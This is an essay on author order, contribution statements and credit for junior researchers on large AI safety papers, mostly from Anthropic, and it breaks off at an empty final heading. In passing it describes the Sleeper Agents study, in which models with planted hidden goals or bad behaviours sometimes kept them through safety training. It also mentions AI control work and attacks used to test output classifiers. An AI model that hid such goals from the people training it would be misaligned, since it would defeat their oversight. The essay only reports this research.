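# Large multi-author AI safety papers and credit for junior researchers

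## Why do some AI safety papers have dozens of authors?

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the experimental work tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, and some of the resulting papers have twenty, thirty or more than forty authors. When employers, universities and funders judge a researcher they have never worked with, they often look first at a paper's byline, its list of authors. A long byline makes researchers harder to judge, especially junior ones, who have few other papers.

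Other sciences had long author lists before AI safety did. More than 2,800 researchers took part in mapping the human genome in 2001, and the 2016 discovery of gravitational waves involved over 3,500 authors. In computer science, the share of single-author papers had fallen to about 7% by the 2010s, and author lists in language-processing research have also grown. Chris Olah, who later worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019) that many of the most significant machine learning papers of the preceding years came from collaborations of 20 or more people.

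### What the order of names means

Machine learning papers usually list the two most prominent names first and last. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) describes this "sentinel" order in two neighbouring fields. The first author typically did the most work, the last author is the main supervisor, and the middle authors are usually listed in order of decreasing contribution.

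Some evidence suggests that people in machine learning do order names this way. *Understanding gender equity in author order assignment* draws on interviews with 38 students and faculty in machine learning and human-computer interaction, and on an analysis of papers from three top conferences between 1996 and 2016. The most junior author was more likely to come first, and the most senior was more likely to come last. For women, these effects disappeared or reversed, so author order is a less reliable guide to seniority than it looks.

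Two people who share the leading role can mark themselves as co-first authors, normally with an asterisk and a note about equal contribution. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026), which covers biomedicine, found that about 38% of authors with such a mark were at or very near the front of the byline, with a smaller cluster near the end, where supervisors share the last position. The mark can also cover many more people. The NeuroDojo blog post *“Equal contribution” statements don’t mean much* (2024) cites the paper on AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, which credits 19 authors with equal contributions, although the Nobel Prize for that work went to two people.

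An asterisk beside an author's name can also mean different things in different versions of the same paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of a language model's inner workings, has asterisks beside its first two names. In one version they stand for "equal contribution", but on the original web page they stand for "core contributor", a looser label for someone central to the work.

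The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains that joint work in most areas of mathematics is a sharing of ideas that can't be divided up afterwards, so mathematicians traditionally list authors alphabetically. Almost 60% of joint mathematics papers from 2009 to 2013 listed authors this way, and "first author" has no general meaning in the field. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) lists theoretical computer science among the fields with the same tradition, so a single computer science department can use both alphabetical and contribution-based order.

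Alphabetical author order is rare across science as a whole. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, estimated that fewer than 4% of publications in 2011 used it intentionally. This estimate corrects for chance, since two names fall into alphabetical order half the time by luck. The 60% figure for mathematicians comes with no mention of such a correction, so some of it is presumably luck. Waltman also found that alphabetical order was relatively more common on papers with either very few or very many authors. Solen and colleagues note that some teams mix the two systems, keeping meaningful first and last positions and alphabetising everyone in between.

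The American Mathematical Society warns that young mathematicians sometimes suffer when outsiders misread the field's custom of listing authors alphabetically. The same can happen to researchers in the middle of an alphabetical author list on a machine learning paper, because readers may take their position for a ranking.

A contribution statement, usually near the end of a paper, describes what each author did, which a list of names doesn't show. Some journals have authors choose from the 14 standard roles in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), while others let them use their own words. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's character during its initial training, has a short free-form statement covering fifteen people. Three led the project from start to finish, ran the vast majority of the experiments and led the writing. Three more helped with early versions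 of the tests, four contributed during the initial stages, two helped with editing and conceptual guidance, and three were senior supervisors, one of whom gave close input throughout.

### Ethan Perez and Anthropic

Many of the papers at issue involve Ethan Perez. According to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he earned a PhD in computer science at New York University with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, and in 2022 became a research scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He also mentors for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. According to the MATS profile, also titled *Ethan Perez*, he leads a team at Anthropic that works on AI control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model from doing damage), adversarial robustness (resistance to attempts to make a model misbehave) and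 other safety topics.

Perez works with many people outside his employer. In a 2024 interview, he said he does "a lot of external collaborations" through two programmes, MATS and the Astra Fellowship. One of his two interviewers, Henry Sleight, was then an Astra fellow on one of his projects.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* and *Sleeper Agents* are well-known safety papers with many authors. In the interview, Perez described *Sleeper Agents* as recent work by his team on whether the usual safety training can remove a hidden goal or a planted bad behaviour from a model. In some cases, the training failed to remove it.

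Anthropic presents large teams as a deliberate choice. It tells applicants in its job advertisements that its staff work as "a single cohesive team" on a few big projects, and it likens AI research to physics and biology as much as to traditional computer science. These advertisements describe an ambition, but a company that organises itself like an experimental physics group can expect its papers to have long author lists too.

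### How the list grows

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists 47 authors, with a long alphabetical run in the middle, but its experiment was too small to explain that number. The experiment tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI system on questions that were hard for both. Ten participants, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions, answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot and another 100 without. Sam Bowman led the project, wrote much of the paper and did all the experimental work that the contribution statement does not assign to someone else.

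The contribution statement credits 38 of the paper's 47 authors with developing "otherwise-unpublished models or infrastructure" on which the experiment depended, and describes the other nine people's work individually. Participants in the experiment talked to a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which Anthropic had built but not released.

"Otherwise-unpublished" matters here because a model without its own paper has no standard reference to cite. Researchers who build on a public tool can cite the paper that introduced it, as Olah urges them to do for software such as PyTorch and datasets such as ImageNet. Olah also asks researchers to cite code and unpublished work. Anthropic had already published the training method, but this model was a different version, which the company had trained only to be helpful and not also to be harmless.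 Bowman's team could have cited the model as unpublished work, but chose to make its builders authors.

A team could also thank such people in the acknowledgements instead of listing them as authors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used machines at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and mentions the centre in its acknowledgements, but its contribution statement doesn't list any of the fifteen contributors for running the computers. The need for infrastructure therefore explains why many people were involved in a paper, but they are named as authors because the team decided that their work counts as authorship. Olah argues in the essay that teams should be generous in this decision, because leaving out someone who deserves credit often does more harm than including someone who does not.

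Tools and computing also add names when engineering is a large part of the research. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the clearest case, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model in use at the time. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that splits a model's internal activity into separate pieces, many of which correspond to concepts a person can recognise. Anthropic's interpretability team had made the method work on a one-layer toy model eight months earlier. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained three sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million pieces. Such work needs special software for running the model, for instance to let a researcher alter its internal activity halfway through a computation. All 26 authors were at Anthropic, and an outside group could not have run the experiment without the company's cooperation.

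In a comment on a MATS report about the kinds of people AI safety organisations want to hire, a member of the interpretability team wrote that the paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible without research engineers", and pointed readers to the part of the contribution statement on infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms. The commenter was arguing that the report undervalued engineers, and the team was hiring at the time, which probably explains some of the emphasis. But the claim is easy to believe given the scale of the training runs.

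Studies with human participants can add authors from yet another kind of organisation. Bowman's team hired Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to recruit, train and pay its participants, and three Surge employees became authors for recruiting and managing them. The ten participants did not become authors, although their notes on how they had questioned the chatbot supplied much of the paper's qualitative findings. Bowman and colleagues thanked them by name in the acknowledgements.

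Outside collaborators also add to the author list. Kamilė Lukošiūtė contributed writing and reviewed transcripts for the oversight paper as an independent researcher, before starting at Anthropic. Fellowships regularly supply such collaborators. Projects sometimes merge, too. In the interview, Perez advised anyone who discovers that another group has made progress on exactly the same problem to "just team up" or move to another area. He thought real duplication was rare. When it does occur and the groups join forces, both groups share one byline.

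### Who writes with whom

It is harder to say whether these habits are typical of the field. The best attempt at an overall picture is *What holds AI safety together?*, in which a group of social science PhD students analyzed 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 different authors from 363 institutions, so they average at least nine authors each. The true average must be higher, since some people appear on several papers.

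The students chose the papers by hand, aiming for what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, found others through social media, the field's online forums and prominent researchers' publication lists, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. Then they drew a network in which two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. Each tie from a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), which reduces the influence of very large papers. The tie from a two-author paper has a weight of 1, while each tie from a 26-author paper like *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have a weight of 0.2. This only partly corrects for size, because each of those 26 people would still have 25 ties, with a total weight of 5, compared with 1 for someone on a two-author paper.

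Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. A small number of people with more than one affiliation across their papers hold it together. They make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had switched between universities and companies in mid-career.

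Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any university did, but elite universities were at the centre of the network and the three companies ranked much lower. The students call the companies "surprisingly insular", though this is perhaps less surprising given how their papers are produced. When the model, the computers and the engineers are all at one company, most of the authors are too. On the oversight paper, 43 of the 47 were at Anthropic. A paper written entirely within one company creates no ties to other institutions, however many authors it has.

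Commenters on the post doubted that the sample could support strong conclusions. One called 200 papers "quite small" and pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. This commenter guessed that including similar programmes would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the sample. Another objected that a canon is a narrow and subjective basis for the analysis, noting that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, just one of the papers in it. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective set.

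The missing fellowship papers matter particularly for the finding about insularity, because fellowships draw mentors from both companies and universities. The students also acknowledged that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. A fellow who works under an Anthropic mentor but lists their graduate school is counted in the network as a university author.

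## How are author order and contribution statements decided, and how should they be read?

The oversight paper by Bowman and colleagues lists 47 names in three blocks of 7, 38 and 2, separated by gaps. The people in the first and third blocks are core contributors, according to a footnote on the first page. The contribution statement comes after the conclusion, and a reader needs the byline, footnote and statement together to work out what anyone did.

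### One byline, name by name

The first block starts with Sam Bowman, who led the project. Jeeyoon Hyun, second, built the web page participants used to talk to the model. Ethan Perez, third, "consulted extensively" and developed one of the baseline techniques. The three Surge AI employees and Kamilė Lukošiūtė, the independent researcher, are next. The last block is Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, who oversaw the project.

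The nine core contributors are the same people whose work the contribution statement describes individually. On this paper, "core contributor" seems to mean someone who worked on the project itself, rather than on the models and computer systems it relied on. The label doesn't imply similar amounts of work, since it covers both Bowman, who did most of the experiments, and the staff of an outside contractor.

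The paper gives no rule for the order inside the first block. Bowman is first author in the usual sense, but an outsider can't tell whether the team thought Hyun's web page mattered more than Perez's advice or Lukošiūtė's writing. Affiliation may have affected the order, since the three Surge employees are listed together and the one independent researcher comes last of the seven. The asterisks beside Bowman's and Kaplan's names here only mark the people to contact about the paper.

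The middle block is alphabetical by first name, from Amanda Askell in eighth place to Zac Hatfield-Dodds in 45th, so the order within it is not a ranking of importance. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is 14th and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, is 16th because their first names start with C and D.

Citations can make an alphabetical author list look like a ranking because they remove the clues to its order. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) cites the oversight paper in a reference list that runs the names together without gaps and shortens first names to initials. The middle block, which is alphabetical by first name, then begins Askell, Jones, Chen, Goldie, Mirhoseini, McKinnon. The entry also has only 45 of the 47 names. Jack Clark and one of the two Amodeis (Daniela or Dario) are missing.

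### Statements arranged by type of work

Bai and colleagues wrote a much longer statement in the same year than Bowman and colleagues, who gave their middle authors a single sentence. The Bai paper, which has 51 authors, introduced a way of training a model to be harmless using a short list of written principles. The statement has separate paragraphs for the model's initial training, reinforcement learning (training by reward), sampling and evaluation, the computing cluster, research, writing and other contributions.

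Jared Kaplan is the last author, which normally suggests a supervisor, but according to the research paragraph he developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues and ran some of the first experiments. Yuntao Bai, the first author, developed the method further and carried out most of the experiments. Kaplan and Bai drafted the paper together.

This statement also helps explain the middle block of the oversight paper's author list. It names 23 of the 38 people there, most of them for a specific piece of Anthropic's infrastructure. For example, Nova DasSarma and Eli Tran-Johnson managed the computing cluster, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the core software for reinforcement learning. They were probably credited on the oversight paper for the same work, though neither paper confirms this.

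The contribution statement doesn't mention 19 of the 51 authors, and it has no closing sentence that credits the remaining authors as a group. The acknowledgements thank three of the 19 (Jamie Kerr, Jeffrey Ladish and Timothy Telleen-Lawton) for their "help and support", as if they were not authors. The statement also credits Jennifer Zhou with work on data, but she is not on the byline.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) has 49 authors and uses nearly the same format. It tests whether models give less biased answers when simply asked to, and it lists who built each of the three experiments. Nicholas Schiefer, the third author, implemented the two that used existing tests of stereotyping. Thomas Liao, the fourth, developed a new test for racial discrimination with Amanda Askell and implemented it. An employer could ask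 Liao about that specific experiment in an interview, which isn't possible with most middle authors of such papers.

The paragraphs on infrastructure are less informative, because they repeat those in the earlier paper almost word for word. They therefore credit four people who are not authors of the new paper. Jennifer Zhou is again one of them, and the other three, Carol Chen, Tom Conerly and Andy Jones, were authors of the earlier paper. Yuntao Bai, the earlier paper's first author, is now among 19 people whose contributions are not described individually. A closing sentence credits them collectively with models, infrastructure or other contributions that made the experiments possible.

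Reusing the text was reasonable, since the new experiments ran on much the same systems. But the reused paragraphs record who built Anthropic's systems in general, rather than who worked on a given paper. The research and writing paragraphs are much better evidence of who contributed to that paper.

### Two later papers from Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states more of its rules for author order. The paper is about separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Its byline has eight names in the first block, about thirty in the middle and three at the end. According to a footnote, the first and last blocks are core contributors and the middle is alphabetical, this time by surname.

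Seven of the first eight authors are marked as equal contributors. Mrinank Sharma, the first of them, shares a second mark with Ethan Perez for "equal advising", so he is both a co-first author and a joint supervisor. According to the contribution statement, Perez supervised the first stages of the project and Sharma the later ones.

The claim of equal contribution is hard to check against the statement, which lists what people worked on but only hints at how much they did. Sharma and colleagues credit Meg Tong with seven pieces of work, including the generation of training data and a library of tricks for attacking the model. They credit Jorrit Kruthoff with two, co-leading the training of the classifiers and co-leading the experiments on them. Alwin Peng has six credits but no equal-contribution mark. None of this proves that the marks are wrong, because training the classifiers may have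 taken longer than several smaller jobs together.

Only the final sentence covers the ten middle authors. It lists feedback, discussions, writing, models and infrastructure, joined by "and/or", so readers can't tell whether one of the ten spent months on a tool or commented on a draft. The sentence in the 2022 oversight paper is more specific, since it at least credits everyone it covers with work on models or infrastructure.

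*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that made the system cheaper to run, has 29 authors, and its contribution statement lists them all. Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei are co-first authors, and each led a different half of the work. Cunningham led the methods for the probes, which are very small detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity. Wei led the larger classifiers, which assess an answer together with the question that prompted it. Of the other four people in the first block, Andrew Persic and Jordan Abderrachid worked on the probes, and Zihan Wang and Alwin Peng assisted Wei.

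The author list on this paper has three blocks of 6, 21 and 2 names, separated by gaps. Abderrachid is the last name in the first block, and the middle block is alphabetical by surname, starting with Raj Agarwal. Without the gaps, Abderrachid looks like the first name in the alphabetical block, so readers will probably count 5, 22 and 2. A citation that drops the gaps can therefore make a core contributor look like a member of the middle block, even though nobody made an error.

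Several people changed position between the two papers. Cunningham moved from the alphabetical middle to the front. Jared Kaplan and Jan Leike moved from the last block to the middle, between Yijin Hua and Mu Lin, and the contribution statement credits them with "high-level guidance". Sharma moved from first to last, although he wrote most of the second paper, which readers usually assume the first author did.

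Cunningham and colleagues name every author in their contribution statement but don't describe each person's work separately. They credit 12 of the 21 middle authors in a single clause, for contributing to the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. Readers still learn what kind of work those 12 did, and Cunningham and colleagues don't use a catch-all sentence for anyone.

| Paper | Authors | Order in the long middle stretch | Authors the statement does not name |
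|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 47 | First name | 38 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 51 | First name, with one exception | 19 |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2023 | 49 | First name | 19 |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Just over 40 | Surname | 10 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 29 | Surname | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but five papers are too few to show that Anthropic has changed its practice. The latest paper also has the shortest author list, and it is easier to describe the contributions of 29 people than of 51. The table does support a way of reading these papers, which is to start from the paper itself rather than a citation, look for a footnote that explains the author blocks, and then search the contribution statement for the person's name. If only a catch-all sentence covers that person, their place in the author list can't show what they did.

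### Rules at other organisations

Companies that publish reports on new models have even more people to credit, and some define their categories more strictly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of language models from Meta, lists people as core contributors if they worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and as contributors if they worked on it for at least one fifth. Both lists are alphabetical by first name.

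A threshold like this leaves less to argue about, since a manager can check it against a calendar. But it measures time, not importance. An engineer who joined a year-long project for one month and solved its worst problem would miss both lists, while someone who stayed throughout and achieved little would be listed as a core contributor.

Meta had used a different system a year earlier. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sorted people into four ranks, two for leadership and two for contributors. It listed them alphabetically by surname within each rank and stated no minimum time. Angela Fan and Aurelien Rodriguez were among the six people under technical and management leadership. The Llama 3 paper lists them as core contributors with no further distinction, so it doesn't show whether they led anything.

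*Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's image generator, groups contributors by impact rather than time spent. Core contributors "had significant impact throughout the project", contributors were partially involved, and advisors gave guidance and expertise. Impact is closer than time to what an employer wants to know, but somebody has to judge what counts as significant, and outsiders can't check that judgement.

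*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the work "a team effort" and lists its authors alphabetically by first name. Thirty core contributors come first, each marked with an asterisk, and the other contributors follow in a second alphabetical list. The last six names are not in alphabetical order. An appendix lists people by role.

A paper that lists its authors alphabetically is still cited under whoever appears first, which can be arbitrary. Ettinger and colleagues cite the Llama 3 paper under Aaron Grattafiori, while Sharma and colleagues cite it under Abhimanyu Dubey. Both first names come early in the alphabet. Neither citation shows who did the most work, so it would be a mistake to count the paper as a first-author publication for either of them.

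Teams can also replace prose with a table. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has one with a row for each of its eleven authors and a column for each of the 14 CRediT roles. This shows each person's roles separately, instead of grouping some people under a phrase like "all other authors", and lets a reader compare two people at a glance. However, a mark under "software" doesn't show which software the person worked on, and in such a table the sentence about Thomas Liao's discrimination test would be reduced to a few marks in his row.

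### How a team settles the order

The five Anthropic papers show what their authors agreed on but not how they reached agreement. Chris Olah's essay *Collaboration & Credit Principles* gives the most detailed advice on the process. He wrote it before co-founding Anthropic and presented it as his personal working principles. It is not company policy, and nothing in the papers shows that their authors followed it.

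Olah's first concern is that nobody should settle authorship in private. He says one person should be responsible for consulting everyone who could plausibly be an author, or who might feel they should be, even if others disagree. Until the team has decided, drafts should say "author order not finalized" or use a collective name instead of an author list, because a provisional order can look like a decision someone has already made alone.

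He then recommends writing the contribution statement before discussing the order, so that everyone starts that discussion with the same account of the project. People find it easier to agree on who did what than on who did more. Listing all the work also makes credit feel less scarce and reminds each author of what the others did, which helps because, as Olah warns, people tend to overestimate their own share.

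If people still disagree, Olah suggests finding out why the position matters to them. Some mainly want recognition inside their organisation, or from one person they respect, and the team can give them that in another way. Others need a particular position for practical reasons. When several people have a claim to be first, the team can make them co-first authors, put them in random order, or do both. A random order only helps if the team explains it in a footnote, because readers will otherwise assume the order is a ranking.

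For a real deadlock, Olah recommends a neutral third party, such as the "Lowest Common Manager" (the nearest manager above everyone involved) or a respected researcher from outside the project. The mediator must both be and appear neutral, because a decision that looks biased can do more damage than the original dispute. Olah also asks managers to take complaints seriously, because people are often ashamed to raise them and worry about seeming unreasonable.

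This matters most for junior researchers, and the essay names them among the people whom credit disputes can hurt, along with remote collaborators and engineers who work with researchers. Several of Olah's warning signs fit the way large safety projects run:

- The team combines several projects into one without combining the author lists.
- Someone worked on an early version that didn't make it into the published result.
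- A collaborator has left the group, or is ill or on holiday while the others decide.
- One person submits code that another wrote, which erases the record of who wrote it.

A fellow whose placement ends months before the paper appears could easily meet two or three of these conditions at once.

Olah argues, in part, that a good contribution statement makes author order less important. That depends on whether people read the statement. According to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017), statements get much less attention than the order of names. If the same is true of the people who hire AI safety researchers, a junior author who gives up a place near the front for a generous description in the contribution statement probably loses more credit than they gain.

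A contribution statement can also result from an unequal negotiation. Machine learning researcher Rieck, in his blog post *Carthusian Citation Credits*, calls these statements useful and wishes the field's conferences and journals would encourage them more. But he points out that it is hard to know whether all the authors agree with the wording, and that power dynamics play a role. A junior researcher who ran most of the experiments may accept "assisted with experiments" from the supervisor who will write their next reference.

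## What do junior researchers do in these projects, and where do their names appear?

Junior researchers who work with Anthropic's safety teams can appear as authors on fellowship papers or company papers. Fellowship papers tend to have fewer authors, with one or two junior researchers listed first and a company mentor at or near the end. Company papers can have dozens of authors, and a junior researcher may appear anywhere in the middle of the list, where names are in alphabetical order.

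*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, has 30 authors, with Tamera Lanham first and Ethan Perez last. The 25 people from Anna Chen in second place to Zac Hatfield-Dodds in 26th are listed alphabetically by first name, and the list doesn't show which of them were new to research. A year earlier, the oversight paper listed Kamilė Lukošiūtė in its first block and described her work. Here she is 11th, between Jackson Kernion and Karina Nguyen.

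*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) cites this paper twice. One reference list entry names all 30 authors. The other lists only the first ten, followed by "et al.", which leaves out both Lukošiūtė and Perez. Perez has many other papers, but a junior middle author may not.

### From a pitch to a first-author paper

Fellowships are the more reliable way for junior researchers to be named near the front of the author list. MATS groups eleven mentors from Anthropic, including Perez and Sam Bowman, into an "Anthropic Stream" with one shared application. The mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week they work on an assigned project, and whoever pitched it is the primary mentor. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors, which is one reason a small project may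 have several senior authors.

According to MATS, fellows in this stream frequently receive funding and mentorship after the programme to finish their projects, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". This claim comes from a page meant to attract applicants, and MATS gives no figure for it. It also seems to describe only the fellows who continue after the programme. MATS used the same wording for its summer 2026 cohort, when it called the stream the "megastream", so this is a standing expectation rather than one cohort's result.

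Anthropic runs its own fellowship in much the same way. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors. The goal is to have a public output, such as a paper, after four months.

In 2024, 36 MATS fellows from various streams stayed for a four-month extension after the ten-week main programme. Almost all wanted to continue because they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could see and judge. Sara Price, one of the fellows, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS", because it left more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. Price now leads alignment training at Anthropic and is one of the eleven mentors.

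About 75% of the extension fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. At most half of the fellows answered the surveys, so those who published may be overrepresented. Besides good research, applicants to the extension needed their mentor's endorsement and their own funding, and 14 of the 50 did not get in. A fellow with a promising half-finished project could therefore miss out on a first-author paper for lack of funding or an endorsement, and readers could not tell this from the byline.

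### Three fellowship papers

*Thought Anchors*, which came out of MATS, has only four authors. It examines which sentences in a model's written reasoning most influence its answer. Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar are co-first authors, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy share the senior position. The team tossed a coin for the order within each pair and explained this in footnotes, as Chris Olah recommends for random orders. Nanda, who has his own MATS stream, was the main supervisor. Perez is not an author.

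The short contribution statement credits Conmy, a supervisor, with proposing one of the paper's three methods, in which researchers remove a sentence, let the model continue from that point 100 times and measure how its answers change. The statement is less helpful about the two first authors, who both "contributed to the research, engineering, and writing". An employer considering only one of them would have to ask who did what.

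The MATS connection is also easy to miss. Bogdan and colleagues list Duke University and the company Aiphabet as the first authors' affiliations, and mention MATS in the acknowledgements. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also uses its acknowledgements to mention MATS support for Julian Minder, one of the three project leads.

Two recent papers that Perez helped supervise have the same two fellows as their first two authors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. It has 14 authors, with Aryo Pradipta Gema first, Alexander Hägele second and Perez last. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which came out six months later, examines whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It has five authors, with Hägele first, Gema second and Perez fourth.

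Each fellow therefore has one first-author paper and one second-author paper from the collaboration. Taking turns is a sensible solution for two people who work together on several projects, because it gives each of them a paper that others will cite under their name, which an equal-contribution mark doesn't. Nothing in the papers shows that they planned it, though. The asterisks in the later paper, beside Hägele and the last author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, only mark the people to contact.

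Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" theory in a 2023 blog post. Hägele and colleagues cite the post and reuse its survey results, so readers can trace the paper's central idea to Sohl-Dickstein, its last author. The main text has no contribution statement, and readers can't tell who designed the new experiments. Kit Fraser-Taliente was sixth author on the earlier of the two papers, but appears in the later one's acknowledgements rather than as an author, with the surname misspelled.

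### What Perez expects from collaborators

Perez described what he looks for in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), a guide for people who work with him on experiments with language models. He gave rough weights to his criteria:

| Weight | Criterion | What a strong collaborator does |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Implementation speed | Discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked |
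| 25% | Getting things to work | Finds out why something failed and fixes it, without waiting for the weekly meeting |
| 10% | Day-to-day direction | Proposes better next steps than the supervisor would |
| 10% | High-level direction | Notices a more important question, or builds a prototype without asking first |
| 5% | Communication | Shares plots and messages that take little time to understand |
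| 5% | Other | Helps teammates and takes feedback well, for example |

The top two rows, which make up 70% of the total, are about getting ideas to work quickly. Perez gives execution even more weight relative to direction for someone on a first project, because he has often set that project's direction himself. He calls the criteria a "north star" and admits that he met some of them only after five years of research. He thinks most people can do well on them after 6 to 18 months of trying.

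Readers of a finished paper can't see whether an experiment took a day or a month, or how many failed attempts came before it. Perez can, so his opinion of a junior collaborator may be based on things the paper leaves out.

Perez's default norms for projects outside Anthropic would produce a much better record. After each full day of work, everyone posts in the project's own Slack channel what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. The people running the experiments present their results on slides every week and decide what to discuss. Perez warns that he may take up to a week to answer a message, and encourages people to book extra meetings. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* includes a comment from one of his fellows, who thought collaborators routinely booked too few.

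Perez treats two or more first-author or co-first-author papers in machine learning as a sign of experience, and invites people who have them to work more independently. But his norms don't cover how to choose the first author or when to discuss it. A team could use the Slack channel to draft an accurate contribution statement, but outsiders can't read the channel.

In the interview about choosing projects, Perez advised most junior researchers to stick to one project at a time. A new researcher has to learn the field and the code, attend meetings and read papers before contributing much. He estimates that working 20 hours a week on a first project produces almost no net output, while working 30 hours yields about ten useful hours. These figures are one supervisor's impressions, not measurements. If he is right, a junior researcher who splits their time among three papers may be a middle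 author on all three and contribute very little to any of them.

### Credit for someone else's idea

Mentors pitch many of these projects, so a fellow who leads one is often carrying out someone else's idea. How much credit the fellow deserves for that depends partly on whether the field is short of good ideas or of people who can make them work. Perez and a critic disagreed about this in the comments under the interview.

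The critic described Perez's method as starting with whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what others are talking about. The critic argued that such projects would reliably lead to publications but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done similar work anyway.

This is a fair worry about some of what Perez recommended, but he had also described starting from a problem and then finding an experiment. Before *Sleeper Agents* settled on its experiment, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of misbehaving model would be worth demonstrating. Perez also sends short proposals to other researchers, and the most useful response is often that a project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

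In reply, Perez told people who dislike his research to ignore his advice on choosing projects. He argued that some existing research agendas are promising but too few people are carrying them out, so a fast and capable group could double the good work on one of them. He agreed that this approach is wrong if the agendas aren't promising. He guessed that he and the critic disagreed about how much progress depends on new ideas versus execution, and recommended a blog post by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers.

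Dettmers (2017) asks who deserves credit for an idea's impact, rather than who had it first. He imagines someone who has thought of everything in deep learning but can't communicate or write code. That person's ideas would have no effect. An idea also needs someone to explain it and someone to make it work, so he gives ideas, communication and implementation a third of the credit each. People in the same role share their third. If one person has the ideas and 1,000 people contribute equally to implementing them, the first gets a third of the credit and each of the others gets 1/3,000.

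Fellows do well under this rule. If a mentor supplies the idea for a paper and two fellows split the experiments and writing equally, each of the three gets a third of the credit. A fellow who did the same work alone would get two thirds. But the argument for equal thirds is weak, because it shows only that an idea needs all three roles to have an effect, and roles can all be necessary without being equally hard to fill. The rule also counts only the people who did the work, while Perez's critic was concerned with everyone who could have done it instead.

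Dettmers's adviser during his master's degree believed that only the first person to publish an idea really mattered, and scolded him in class for disagreeing. Dettmers felt coerced into rewriting an earlier post to match the adviser's view, and later had to find a new adviser. A fellow whose mentor thinks the same way could find it just as hard to argue for credit.

If the field lacks execution, as Perez suggests, a fellow who gets a neglected idea to work deserves much of the credit for its impact. If the critic is right, the work has little impact, and most of the responsibility for that would lie with the mentor who pitched the project, since the fellow had about a week to judge it. The paper would still be evidence of the fellow's skill, because an experiment is just as hard to get right even if another team would have run it a few months later. An employer assessing the fellow's research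 ability therefore mostly doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, though a funder deciding whether the research mattered does.

Ideas and execution are also harder to separate in practice than in a thought experiment. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez was searching large datasets for hard questions to put to language models when a colleague asked whether he had tried generating them with a model. Right after the meeting, she sent him some examples. The project changed direction that week and eventually led to a paper on using language models to find faults in other language models. She made the suggestion in one conversation, but she had also tested it before Perez did. He didn't name her when he told the story in the interview.

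Speed at running experiments may also matter less than it did when Perez gave it 45%. Anthropic reported in 2026 that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas as well as running experiments, so fellows can't count on ideas staying scarce either. MATS still describes the ideal fellow for the Anthropic stream as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

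## Can an outsider tell what a junior author did?

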